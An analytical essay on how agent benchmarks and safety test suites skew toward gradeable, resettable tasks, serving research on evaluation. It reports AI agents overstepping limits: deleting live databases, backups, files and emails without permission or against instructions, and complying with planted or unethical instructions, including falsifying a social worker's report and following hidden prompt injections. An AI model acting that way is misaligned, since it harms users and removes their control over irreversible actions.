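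Making a task messier sometimes helps an agent. One METR task asks for a fact from a collection of documents. METR made a messier version by replacing the folder names with random numbers, giving the files meaningless names, and removing the report's name from the question. People took 53 minutes on this version instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact phrase "AR report", failed to find it because the file was called "ARA report", and guessed. Without the report's name in the question, it searched more broadly.

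### A small test without the grading filter

METR also ran a small experiment on tasks it had not selected for automatic grading. It took five recent issues from one of its code repositories, split one in two, and gave them to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. METR's programmers graded the results by hand, as they would review a colleague's work.

One issue required adding simple comments to ten Python files. METR's programmers could do this in under five minutes, but none of the models succeeded in about 30 attempts. Comments do not change what a program does, so ordinary unit tests could not have graded this task, and a benchmark limited to issues with unit tests would exclude it.

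The combined results were still compatible with those from METR's main suite, provided that task length was measured by how long outside contractors took. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own programmers, who knew the code. The agents would have looked much worse if METR had used the programmers' times. The experiment therefore found no clear drop in agent performance from leaving out the grading filter, but with six tasks from one repository, it could have detected only a very large drop.

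### Has anyone rated the newer suite?

METR has since enlarged its suite, raising the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). It also revised or removed tasks that had confusing descriptions, scoring errors, or loopholes an agent could easily exploit to pass. These changes make the scores more trustworthy, but they don't address the work that was already missing.

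It is unclear whether METR has rated the new suite for messiness. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) says that the suite's roughly 230 tasks vary in messiness, and that the kinds of task that are common at a given length strongly influence the results. METR's web page for new measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, links to analysis code and raw data, but it is unclear whether the data include a separate label for each factor. Without such labels, outsiders cannot count the tasks that allow an irreversible mistake. They also cannot easily rate the tasks themselves, since only about 15% are public.

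*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, by an outside researcher with access to METR's tasks, reports a related analysis. GPT-5.4 inspected each task from inside its environment and rated it on about 25 factors, including whether an agent could check its score with little effort and whether the agent could recover from any state it might reach. The researcher then tested which factors predicted whether four models from late 2025 and early 2026 did better or worse than the task's length would suggest. Only one factor, whether the agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew, was statistically significant in the expected direction, and only on one of three measures.

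This mostly negative result does not refute METR's earlier finding, because the factors, raters and models were all different. The researcher suspects that the method was too crude and the suite too uniform, since it consists of automatically gradable tasks from a few technical fields. Such a suite is poorly suited to studying the effect of automatic grading, because it has almost no tasks graded in other ways for comparison.

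### Other explanations for the skew

Benchmarks might concentrate on software even if every kind of work were equally easy to grade, partly because material for software tasks is easier to get. Public code repositories contain millions of real problems along with their solutions, whereas companies and law firms keep most of their records confidential. But the public projects behind SWE-bench supply the unit tests as well as the bug reports, so work with plenty of public material is often easy to grade too.

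Benchmark designers also tend to be computer scientists. They can write a programming task, solve it themselves and recognise a faulty grader, but they would have to hire lawyers for a legal task. METR recruited many of the people who attempted its tasks through its staff's professional contacts, which made software expertise easier to find than most other kinds.

Designers may also be testing agents where people use them. Software engineering is the largest category of agent activity in Anthropic's usage data, and a benchmark meant to represent current use should reflect that. Wang and colleagues note another defence of the emphasis on software, that agents can use programming for work in many other fields.

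The existing data suggest that gradeability explains only some of what benchmarks leave out. Architecture and engineering receive only 0.7% of benchmark examples, although a program can check many engineering calculations, so a lack of public material or expertise might explain that gap better. Gradeability did limit the choice of tasks in METR's suite. Its designers had plenty of material and expertise in software, but they used only tasks that a program could score, and they acknowledge that this made the tasks less open-ended.

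The breadth of individual benchmarks is similarly hard to interpret. GDPval, whose main results come from human graders, covers 11 of the 23 job families with only 220 tasks, while SWE-bench covers 3 with 2,294. This suggests that designers can cover more kinds of work when they do not require automatic grading. But GAIA, whose short answers a program can check, also covers 11. Designers can evidently cover many job families with automatically gradeable tasks, as long as those tasks leave out the open-ended parts of each job.

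### How to isolate gradeability

To separate these explanations, researchers could look at tasks for which they predict different things. Reconciling two sets of company accounts is fairly easy to grade but lies outside software. Choosing the design of a new program is software work but hard to grade. The explanations predict how common each kind of task should be in benchmarks, relative to its share of real work:

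| Main cause of the skew | Reconciling accounts | Choosing a software design |
|---|---|---|
| Gradeability | Common | Rare |
| Available material | Rare, because most company accounts are private | Common, if projects publish their design discussions |
| Designers' expertise | Rare | Common |
| Current use of agents | Depends on how often people use agents for it | Depends on how often people use agents for it |

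A full study would start with a random sample of tasks from real workplaces, including many that no benchmark contains. Raters who did not know which tasks resembled benchmark tasks would score each one on the four properties of a gradeable task. They would also record whether public material exists, whether a typical benchmark designer could judge the result, and how often people give such work to agents. Researchers could then estimate how much each of these influences the probability p that a benchmark includes a similar task:

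log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × gradeability + c × material + d × expertise + e × use

If b is positive, gradeable tasks are more likely to appear in benchmarks than less gradeable tasks with similar public material, required expertise and use. The estimate would be precise only if the sample contained enough tasks that differ in gradeability but are similar in the other factors, such as hard-to-grade work with plenty of public material. Comparing tasks within one occupation would help because the expertise they require would vary much less.

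Benchmark designers could provide evidence with less effort by publishing the tasks they rejected and their reasons. The V3AST-Bench blueprint scores, for instance, could show how often designers rejected a task only because it was hard to verify. These records would still omit tasks that nobody proposed because they were obviously hard to grade.

Current use is the hardest factor to separate from gradeability. Training on gradeable tasks makes agents better at them, and people then use agents where they work well. Gradeability may therefore influence benchmarks partly by changing what people use agents for. An analysis that holds use constant would leave out this part of the effect and underestimate the total.

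## Do safety test suites for agents show the same skew?

Few designers of agent safety tests write precise rules and check whether agents obey them, though one would expect them to if they simply preferred whatever a program can score. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, reviewed 80 benchmarks of agent safety and security and found that 61% give the agent no safety rule. Another 24% give only a vague goal, such as refusing anything unsafe, without explaining what counts as unsafe. Only 9% state rules that someone could verify.

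These figures complicate the idea that safety suites favour gradeable tasks, but they do not refute it, because they describe what designers tell the agent. A designer can give the agent no rule and still grade it with a program.

### How Hong and colleagues chose and coded the benchmarks

Hong and colleagues searched arXiv, the preprint server, for papers posted between January 2022 and March 2026 whose titles or abstracts contained words such as "benchmark", "agent" and "safety" or "attack". The search returned 553 papers, and 413 remained after they dropped those on robotics and reinforcement learning. They then used GPT-5-nano to screen the titles and abstracts, and removed 112 papers that did not propose a benchmark. One researcher independently labelled 100 papers, and the two sets of labels agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The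 team inspected the remaining 301 papers by hand and excluded 221, mostly because they did not test agents that use tools or did not evaluate safety or security.

They then sorted the 80 benchmarks by the rules each one gives the agent. Many resemble *AgentHarm* (2024), a benchmark of harmful requests in which agents are expected to refuse to forge a passport but are never told that safety comes before obedience.

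| What the agent is told | Example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about safety | AgentHarm's passport request | 49 |
| A vague goal | Decline questions about private information, with "private" undefined | 19 |
| A verifiable rule for every task | An airline agent cannot help once the customer has flown any part of the trip | 5 |
| A verifiable rule for one task | Ask permission before clicking a particular button | 2 |
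| Too little information to classify | | 5 |

The five benchmarks with general rules all test agents that do a narrow job. Four cover customer service and one covers voice assistants in cars. Hong and colleagues argue that designers can list the rules in advance when an agent has few tools and a fixed range of tasks, but that this is much harder for an agent that does anything a user asks.

The large categories are probably about right, but deciding whether a rule is verifiable takes judgment. The team settled borderline cases by discussion. The team may also have missed benchmarks, since only 71% to 78% of the papers they sampled from six major conferences appeared on arXiv under an identical title. A further check of 61 candidates found through citations turned up no more benchmarks with general verifiable rules.

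### A missing rule is not a missing grader

A resettable environment, a rule the agent knows and an automatic score are separate features of a test. InjecAgent, a benchmark of hidden instructions planted in data that the agent reads, counts how often the agent calls the attacker's tool. A program can check that even if the agent has never seen a rule. CAR-bench, the benchmark of in-car assistants, states explicit rules but uses a model judge for part of the score for following them.

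*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) classifies 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026. Of these, 34 run in sandboxes with real or imitation tools, 4 run real tools in containers, 1 has a language model imitate the tools' responses, and 1 uses live websites. Li and colleagues coded how realistic each environment is, not whether testers can reset it, but testers should be able to reset nearly all of the 39 that don't use live websites.

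They found that 28 of the 40 (70%) score with fixed rules or state checks, 7 with a model judge, 4 with both, and 1 with rubrics written by people. Taken at face value, this is a strong preference for grading by program.

There are several reasons to doubt the 70%. The same paper's text calls model judges the dominant approach, which contradicts its own count. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) marks 14 of the 17 agent-safety benchmarks in its table as using a language model to evaluate. The two papers cover different sets of benchmarks, but even where they overlap, Li and colleagues classify InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench as rule-based, whereas the survey marks both as using a model.

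The term "attack success rate" may cause part of the confusion, because it describes what testers count but not how they decide that an attack succeeded. For example, *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack success rate but uses a language model to decide which runs count as harmful. If Li and colleagues inferred the scoring method from the name of the metric, they would have overcounted the rule-based suites.

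The classification of environments has smaller problems. Li and colleagues code SafePro, a benchmark of professional work, as sandboxed rather than containerised, although it runs agents in a Docker container with real software tools. Correcting this would change how realistic the suites look, but not the conclusion that testers can reset most of them.

### Eight suites compared

The 2024 suites used simple environments. AgentHarm has 110 base tasks and 104 imitation tools. Li and colleagues report that GPT-4o completed 48% to 55% of AgentHarm's harmful tasks without any attempt to trick the model. *Agent-SafetyBench* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 agents on 2,000 cases, and none scored above 60% for safety. These results are mainly of historical interest because the models are old.

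Later test suites use more realistic environments. *OS-Harm* runs 150 tasks on OSWorld's simulated computer and covers deliberate misuse, hidden instructions and the model's own misbehaviour. Its automated judge agreed fairly well with human annotators, with F1 scores of 0.76 for task success and 0.79 for safety. (F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) has 356 tasks that use real tools inside a container. Li and colleagues report that, on tasks where something could go wrong, agents behaved unsafely 50% to 86% of the time even when the user's request was harmless.

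Two suites from 2026 cover a wider range of work. *SafePro* (Zhou, Jangam and colleagues, 2026) adapts professional tasks from 51 occupations. *ANCHOR* (Song and Qi, 2026) turns crimes described in US court records into tasks and has an AI system play a persistent malicious user. The eight models tested in *ANCHOR* often refused a direct request, but all eventually complied when the simulated user kept trying.

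The table adds AgentHazard and the airline tasks of τ²-Bench, one of the few suites with verifiable rules. The last column is an interpretation, based on the task descriptions, of how much discretion the agent needs to do the task and the grader needs to judge the result.

| Suite | Environment | Scoring | Length of task | Kind of harm | Need for judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | Imitation tools | Human-written rubrics, with a model judge | 2 to 8 tools | Fraud, cybercrime, disinformation | Low: the requests are openly harmful |
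| Agent-SafetyBench | 349 simulated environments | Model judge trained for the purpose | Short or scripted | Eight types of safety risk | Moderate: some risks are implicit |
| OS-Harm | Simulated computer | Automated judge | Up to 15 steps | Harassment, disinformation, data theft | Moderate |
| OpenAgentSafety | Real tools in a container | Program and model judge | Several turns | Unsafe tool use, privacy | Moderate: some requests are harmless |
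| SafePro | Container with real web search | Model judge with written criteria | Up to 25 turns | Financial loss, bias, misinformation and others | High for the work, lower for the verdict |
| AgentHazard | Isolated containers or restricted sessions | Model judge | Several steps | Data theft, destructive commands | Moderate: each step looks legitimate |
| ANCHOR | Tools imitated by a model | Five model judges | Long sessions | Crimes from court records | High: a judge estimates the scale of harm |
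| τ²-Bench, airline | Simulated bookings and customer | Programs, in Hong and colleagues' tests | One conversation | Wrongful refunds and cancellations | Low for most rules |

Model judges are common in this table, partly because it includes several suites meant to cover complex work. The table is not a random sample of suites, so we cannot tell from it whether Li and colleagues' 70% figure is right, but it shows that some designers include tasks that no simple program could score.

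Most of these suites also report alarming results. In AgentHazard, the worst combination, the model GLM-4.6 running in Claude Code, did harm in 82.9% of cases. Like V3AST-Bench's figures, these do not estimate how often agents do harm in ordinary use.

### SafePro and the limits of a model judge

SafePro is the best evidence against a simple version of the gradeability argument. Zhou and colleagues added an unsafe instruction to each of 195 tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and wrote 80 more tasks from scratch. The 275 tasks cover nine economic sectors, including government, health care and real estate. Zhou and colleagues compared SafePro with six earlier suites, and its instructions are about seven times as long as those in the suite with the next-longest instructions.

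In one task, the agent is asked to write a legal memo about a company's possible privacy violations and to play down the risks so that the law firm keeps a lucrative client. In another, a social worker asks the agent to leave a schoolboy's aggressive behaviour out of a report so that earlier interventions look successful. GPT-5 left it out and said it was following the instruction. A program that inspected files could not easily detect such failures.

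For each task, the designers write one description of safe behaviour and one of unsafe behaviour. GPT-5-mini reads the agent's response and actions and decides whether they match the unsafe description. On this test, unsafe rates ranged from 22.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 76.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The ranking seems fairly robust to the choice of judge. Three different models graded three of the agents and ranked them in the same order, although the unsafe rates they gave one agent ranged from 55.6% to 63.8%. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement with human experts, because different models can make the same mistakes.

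The planted instruction makes grading much easier because the judge only has to decide whether the legal memo plays down the risks as the user asked, not whether its advice is good. SafePro therefore tests whether an agent goes along with an unethical request during skilled work, but not whether it would give an honest client bad advice by mistake. Testing that would require a judge who knows the law.

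SafePro also records the harm each task could lead to, such as a client making an uninformed decision, but the designers predict this harm. The run ends when the agent has written the memo, and nobody observes what a client does with it.

### Does a good score on one suite carry over to another?

The mix of harms would matter less if an agent that did well on one kind also did well on the rest. Li and colleagues tested this by comparing twelve models on AgentHarm, InjecAgent, AgentDojo (which also tests hidden instructions) and ODCV-Bench, which puts agents under pressure to meet a business target by breaking rules. They measured agreement between the four rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated. W was 0.10, no better than chance. Grok 4.20, for instance, was the least safe model on AgentHarm and the safest on AgentDojo.

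This is a reason not to treat agent safety as a single quantity, but the experiment is too weak to show that the four risks are independent. Ten of the twelve models scored exactly zero on InjecAgent, so that suite barely ranks them. The AgentDojo results are also strange, because the attacks succeeded every time against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which never failed on InjecAgent. Li and colleagues attribute the AgentDojo result to capable models following every instruction they read, including the attacker's. A scoring error could produce a similar pattern, so the result needs independent replication.

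### Which irreversible harms do the suites include?

Deletion, payment and disclosure appear often in safety test suites for agents. AgentHazard has categories for destructive actions and data theft, and V3AST-Bench, the suite of coding tasks, covers both. *AgentAbstain* (2026) includes mass deletion, financial transfers and public broadcasts among its serious failures. SafePro has 67 tasks on property or financial loss, its largest named category, and 27 on disclosure of information.

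Each of these harms happens at a clear moment, so a grader can look for the missing file, the transfer or the message, even if the full damage comes later. Three other kinds of harm are much rarer in the suites.

**Damaged relationships.** None of the eight suites in the table measures whether an agent's conduct causes its user to lose a customer or supplier. The nearest example in Li and colleagues' larger set is MAGPIE, whose 200 tasks require agents to share some information to reach an agreement but keep the rest private. Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked up to 50.7% of the sensitive information, even when instructed not to. MAGPIE would therefore capture something like an agent revealing that its company has no other supplier, but not a price rise at the next renewal.

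None of the eight suites measures the consequences of bad advice, which someone may act on months later. SafePro includes misleading professional documents, but it scores them as soon as the agent writes them.

**Effects that build up across sessions.** Li and colleagues found no benchmark that systematically measures how safety changes over extended use. Six of their 40 benchmarks focus on an agent's memory or stored documents, but all six test attacks, such as planting false information for the agent to retrieve later. None tests whether an agent loses a safety instruction when it summarises a long conversation to save space. AgentHazard covers harm that accumulates over many steps, but each of its runs in the agent framework OpenClaw takes place in a container with no persistent state, so nothing carries over to another task.

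*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) is a partial exception. It exposes an agent to an invented secret, deletes the original memory record, and then asks the agent for the secret. Summaries and other traces may survive the deletion. In the main test, a single question recovered the secret from a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in about two thirds of cases, compared with none for otherwise matched agents that had never seen it. The harm is delayed, but the test still has a resettable environment and an exact answer, so some effects that persist over time can evidently be graded once someone thinks of a suitable test.

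Researchers may still test for harms that are missing from these samples. Eight suites are a small selection, and the larger reviews found papers by searching for words such as "safety", "risk" and "attack". A researcher who tested whether agents negotiate well, or whether their business advice leads to profits, would probably call the test a capability benchmark, so both reviews could miss it even if it included the kind of harm that safety suites lack.

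Li and colleagues found that only two of the 40 suites, ToolEmu and ODCV-Bench, weight harms by severity. (Li and Fung helped create ODCV-Bench.) AgentHazard reports an average severity from 0 to 10 alongside its success rate, but a model rates the severity of each run. Most suites count a needless notification and a large mistaken transfer as one failure each, so their scores don't measure safeguard coverage, which depends on expected harm.

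### How much can fixed rules enforce?

Hong and colleagues also asked how many safety requirements ordinary software could enforce, through controls they call symbolic guardrails. For example, if a customer asks to cancel a ticket, a program can check that the ticket belongs to that customer before letting the agent proceed.

They tested this idea on the rules of three benchmarks. For τ²-Bench and CAR-bench, they treated each sentence of the written policy as a possible requirement. MedAgentBench, which covers medical records, has no safety policy, so they used language models and an automated hazard analysis to generate one. After setting aside sentences that were not requirements on the agent, they judged whether any of six types of guardrail could enforce each of the rest:

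| Benchmark | Requirements | Enforceable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 51 | 42 | 82% |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 17 | 94% |
| MedAgentBench | 57 | 34 | 60% |
| Total | 126 | 93 | 74% |

Most of the enforceable requirements need only simple checks. Just five, all from MedAgentBench, require more complex methods, such as tracking where information came from.

The requirements that software could not enforce involve tone, made-up information, the order of a conversation, or common sense. For example, an airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. A program could block compensation until the customer types the exact word "compensation", but that would change the rule, because customers can explicitly ask in other words.

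The 74% figure may not carry over to other work, because the study favored verifiable rules, which are more likely to be rules a program can enforce. τ²-Bench and CAR-bench qualified because they state verifiable rules, and the study prompted a model to write verifiable rules for MedAgentBench. Only seven of the 80 benchmarks in the review state such rules.

Hong and colleagues planned to reconstruct rules for the 20 narrow benchmarks that lacked general verifiable ones, but gave up because the tasks often contradicted each other. In one customer-management benchmark, the agent should refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a sales lead is qualified, but should answer an almost identically worded question in another task, so no consistent rule fits both. This failure suggests that the share would be lower in the other benchmarks, at least until their designers decided what they wanted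 agents to do.

The percentage also gives every requirement the same weight, whether it concerns the agent's tone or a refund. It measures the share of a written policy that software can enforce, so it is not an estimate of safeguard coverage. Hong and colleagues consider it conservative for these policies, since others might find ways to enforce more of the rules.

### A safeguard with no measured failures

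In their last experiment, Hong and colleagues ran agents with and without the guardrails. Without the guardrails, agents broke at least one enforceable rule in 20% to 78% of tasks, depending on the model and benchmark, even though their instructions included the rules. With the guardrails, the violation rate was zero.

Agents also completed at least as many tasks with the guardrails as without them. On CAR-bench, GPT-5's success rate rose from 59% to 72%. The increase on τ²-Bench, from 68% to 70%, was too small to distinguish from chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that when the software blocks an action and explains why, the agent can try a better one. These results are good evidence that a fixed control is worth having for rules that software can check.

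However, the zero follows from the experiment's design, because the same programs define violations and block them, and violations of rules that software cannot check are left out. For MedAgentBench, the experiment also leaves out rules for which the team did not build a guardrail, including ten that required medical expertise, such as knowing the right dosage units for each drug.

CAR-bench's own policy score allows a small comparison with a broader grader, because it covers the whole policy and relies partly on a model judge. With guardrails, that score was 0.97 on 100 tasks, which implies about three failures where the programs found none, though the judge may have been wrong about those three. Without guardrails, the score implies about 17 failures, fewer than the 21 the programs found. The comparison shows that a safeguard's measured success can depend on whether the grader checks more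 than the rules the safeguard enforces, but it cannot show how much harm the guardrails miss.

### Graders, environments or harms?

The skew is clearest in the environments. By Li and colleagues' count, 39 of 40 suites use isolated or imitation systems, and the runs end before anyone outside could react. More realistic software does not necessarily help. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) runs 580 scenarios on frameworks that companies use to build real agents, such as LangChain, and contrasts them with the simulated Python environments of earlier suites. A production framework makes the agent more realistic, but it does not add the people an agent would deal with outside a test, such as a supplier who remembers the last dispute.

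The selection of harms is skewed in a related way. Suites include many harms that a grader can recognise in the record or final state of a run, and few that depend on how people respond later. Some of this skew comes from the choice of environment, because a short run in a closed environment can't include those later responses. But AfterDeleteBench shows that designers could include more delayed effects while keeping resets and precise scores.

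The evidence of a skew in the graders is weaker. Most suites may be scored by programs, but the published classifications conflict, and designers have used model judges to test legal memos and social workers' reports. Safety designers seem more willing to give up automatic scoring by ordinary code than any of the other three properties of a gradeable task. They nearly always keep the reset and the fast feedback. Better judges alone would therefore not let suites cover the missing harms, because they would still have only the records of short runs to grade.

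It is unclear how far gradeability caused these choices. Many designers come from computer security, where the usual question is whether an attacker can make a system misbehave. They might have chosen theft and deletion even if slow harms were just as easy to grade. In 17 of Li and colleagues' 40 suites, the danger comes from a harmful request or from malicious content in the agent's environment. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* describes the same emphasis on explicit threats and responds with 300 tasks in which the user's instructions are harmless and the danger lies in the context or the result. Attack success rates exceeded 90% even for some models with safety training. Designers can thus test more causes of harm while still using short, resettable tasks.

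## Do irreversible harms concentrate in tasks that are hard to grade?

Nobody has shown that irreversible harms concentrate in tasks that are hard to grade. The idea is plausible because work that needs judgment often involves other people, and an agent cannot take back an email a customer has already read. But agents have done some of their best-documented damage by deleting files and databases, and a program can detect a missing database in seconds.

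The claim combines three premises:

1. Hard-to-grade tasks offer more opportunities for irreversible actions.
2. Agents err more often in those tasks.
3. Each error does more harm, because people notice it late.

Each premise concerns one factor in a simple product:

expected irreversible harm per hour of work = opportunities per hour × chance of an error at each opportunity × average harm per error

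Expected irreversible harm per hour is the number of opportunities for harm per hour, times the agent's error rate per opportunity, times the average harm per error. Irreversible harm concentrates in hard-to-grade work if this product is larger there than in gradeable work. The three factors don't all have to be larger, because one can outweigh another. For example, if hard-to-grade work offers half as many opportunities per hour, but agents err twice as often per opportunity and each error does three times as much harm, the expected harm per hour is 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 3 times as high.

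The premise that people discover mistakes later in hard-to-grade tasks is partly true by definition, since slow feedback is one thing that makes a task hard to grade. A fair test would sort tasks by whether a program could score the immediate result, then measure how long people take to notice mistakes in each group.

### Gradeable tasks can be irreversible

Gradeability and reversibility are separate properties, and tasks exist with every combination of the two:

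| | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Gradeable | Renaming files in a folder with a full version history | Deleting a database that has no backup |
| Hard to grade | Drafting a marketing plan that a manager will revise | Negotiating a settlement with a supplier by email |

If most irreversible harm comes from tasks like the database deletion, designers can test for it with their existing methods, but if most comes from tasks like the negotiation, a suite of gradeable tasks will miss most of it.

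A program can grade only part of many real tasks. When an agent sends a payment in cryptocurrency, for example, a program can check the amount and the recipient, but deciding whether the purchase was sensible takes judgment.

### How often do agents take irreversible actions?

Anthropic's autonomy study is the broadest evidence of what agents do in practice. It covers 998,481 tool calls, of which about 8,000 (0.8%) appeared to be irreversible. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of all calls. Nearly half the calls were in software engineering, while customer service, sales, finance and the other fields Anthropic names each made up no more than a few percent.

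The 0.8% figure combines all fields, so it cannot show whether irreversible actions are more common in customer service than in programming. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action, emailing a customer, comes from work that is often hard to grade, but one example cannot show how common such actions are in that work.

Privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from inspecting the data behind Claude's classifications. In checks on other data, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involved, but it sometimes reported a human when there was none, so the 73% figure is an upper bound. Claude also could not reliably distinguish real actions from simulated ones, and Anthropic suspects that several of the riskiest groups of calls were security tests, so some of the 8,000 irreversible actions may have changed nothing outside a test.

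The per-call rate also doesn't show how irreversible calls are distributed across tasks. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task with 100 calls would have a 1 − 0.992^100 ≈ 55% chance of including at least one. If irreversible calls were instead clustered in a few tasks, most tasks would include none. The sample also gives more weight to tasks that take many calls. If an agent always edits files 199 times and then publishes the result, only one in 200 of its calls is irreversible, but every task ends in an irreversible action.

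Irreversible calls' share of harm can also differ from their share of calls. If the average irreversible call carried 1,000 times the expected harm of the average reversible one, the 0.8% of calls that are irreversible would account for 89% of the expected harm. Harm also varies among irreversible calls, but an email that confirms an appointment counts the same as one that admits liability.

Anthropic had Claude rate the risk of each call from 1 to 10 and averaged the ratings for groups of similar calls. The riskier groups included moving reactive chemicals in laboratories (4.8), retrieving patients' medical records (4.4), responding to fire emergencies (3.6) and deploying fixes to live web applications (3.6). A program can check whether an agent retrieved the right patient's record or whether a website still works after a fix, but judging advice in a fire takes an expert. The ratings are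 rough, but they don't suggest that risky work is confined to hard-to-grade tasks.

### The tools that people build for agents

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute examined the tools available to agents rather than the calls agents make. Stein collected 177,436 public tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, all using the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to other software. A language model sorted them into tools that read data, tools that analyse it, and "action tools" that change something outside the agent. The share of downloads that were action tools rose from 27% to 65% over the period.

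Stein measured how consequential the work was by matching each tool to an occupation in the O\*NET database. O\*NET surveys workers about how their decisions usually affect other people or their employer's reputation and finances, and converts the answers to a score from 0 to 100. Stein treats scores above 75 as high stakes and scores from 50 to 75 as medium.

Most action tools support medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration. Finance is the main exception, with more action tools than the overall pattern would predict. The number of servers (packages of tools) that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. In other high-stakes occupations, the tools usually handle less consequential parts of the job. Medical tools, for example, process images but don't authorise prescriptions.

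The growth of payment tools counts against the premise that opportunities for irreversible harm concentrate in hard-to-grade tasks. Stein notes that cryptocurrency payments are harder to reverse than ordinary ones, but a program can still check where the money went.

The stakes of an occupation are only a rough guide to the harm a tool can do. Systems administration counts as medium stakes, although an administrator's tool can wipe out a company's records. Stein also leaves reversibility to future work, so the study does not measure how many tools allow irreversible harm. Its download figures cover 3,854 of the 19,388 servers and count installations, not use. The study does not cover private tools, which may include more dangerous ones.

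General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and nearly all of those downloads were of tools that can take actions. An agent can use the same browser tool to book a flight, which is easy to check, or to argue with a stranger, which isn't. As these tools spread, it becomes harder to infer what agents do from a count of tools.

### Do agents err more often in hard-to-grade tasks?

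The evidence that agents err more often on hard-to-grade tasks is indirect. METR found lower success rates on messier tasks, but only one of its 16 messiness factors concerns automatic scoring. When METR graded a few ordinary software tasks by hand, it found no clear drop in performance.

In Anthropic's usage data, Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the public API, 87% of calls on the simplest tasks have some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. If hard-to-grade tasks resemble complex ones, agents may be less certain on them and people may catch fewer of their errors. But complex tasks can be easy to grade. One of Anthropic's examples is writing a compiler, whose output a developer can test automatically. The study also contains no error rates.

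Even measured error rates would not show whether irreversible harms concentrate in hard-to-grade tasks, because many errors are harmless. An agent that gives up on a negotiation has failed but conceded nothing. A more capable agent might fail less often but do more damage, because it gets as far as sending the offer. Testing the claim requires the rate of harmful errors at irreversible steps, which test suites rarely report for hard-to-grade work.

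Agents are trained heavily on tasks that a program can score, and they may be less reliable at work they have practised less. This gives some reason to expect irreversible harms to concentrate in tasks that are hard to grade.

Human supervision could instead lead to more irreversible errors in work that is easy to check, because people give agents more freedom to do it. Anthropic points out that software is easy to test and review, while checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort, which could slow the growth of trust. A law firm that distrusts an agent might let it draft letters but not send them. Claude Code users, by contrast, relax their controls as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and this share passes 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupt more often,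 in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, but an interruption may come too late to stop a deletion.

### Deletion is the main counterexample

News reports repeatedly describe coding agents deleting data. *Stop your AI agent dropping your database*, a blog post by Prisma, which sells database tools, lists several cases. In one, a company using the coding service Replit lost a live database in July 2025 during a freeze on changes. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* covers an alleged deletion by Claude Code, and OpenAI's Codex also deleted files in 2026. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* described the reported loss of months of editing work on a finished season.

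A program could detect each of these losses by comparing a list of files or database tables before and after the run, but it might not be able to decide whether the agent had permission. Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space, and the agent deletes a folder of old photographs. Whether the request covered the photographs depends on what the user meant. Test designers can avoid this problem by writing an explicit rule, such as "delete only temporary files", though real users often don't write one.

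The same uncertainty can affect other actions, such as sending email. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026) reports a user's unverified claim that ChatGPT emailed the FBI from their Gmail account. A mail log could show whether the email was sent, but perhaps not whether an earlier instruction amounted to permission.

### Four incidents from ordinary use

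On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. Nobody had asked for the deletion. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, which hosted the database, says in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent treated deletion as a step towards fixing an unrelated problem. A grading program could have checked for both the missing data and the breach of a simple rule against deleting live databases.

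A check of the database would not have shown the disruption at the rental counters. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that some of the car rental businesses using PocketOS could find no record of people who had arrived to collect a car. Staff rebuilt bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Whether the PocketOS data loss counts as irreversible also depends on when it is classified. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, early messages from Railway indicated that it could not recover the data. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, described the loss of about three months of records as permanent. Railway then restored all the data, but the rental firms could not recover their lost working time.

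In February 2026, the agent OpenClaw deleted hundreds of emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta. She had told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her explanation that the size of the inbox forced the agent to condense its record of the conversation, losing her instruction in the process. A program could have fully graded this failure by checking whether each deletion followed an approval.

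Yue had in effect tested the agent for weeks on what she called a "toy inbox", and it behaved well there. Her test missed the failure because the inbox was too small, and a better grader would not have helped. Li and colleagues found no benchmark that tests whether an agent loses a safety instruction in this way, although the failure is easy to score.

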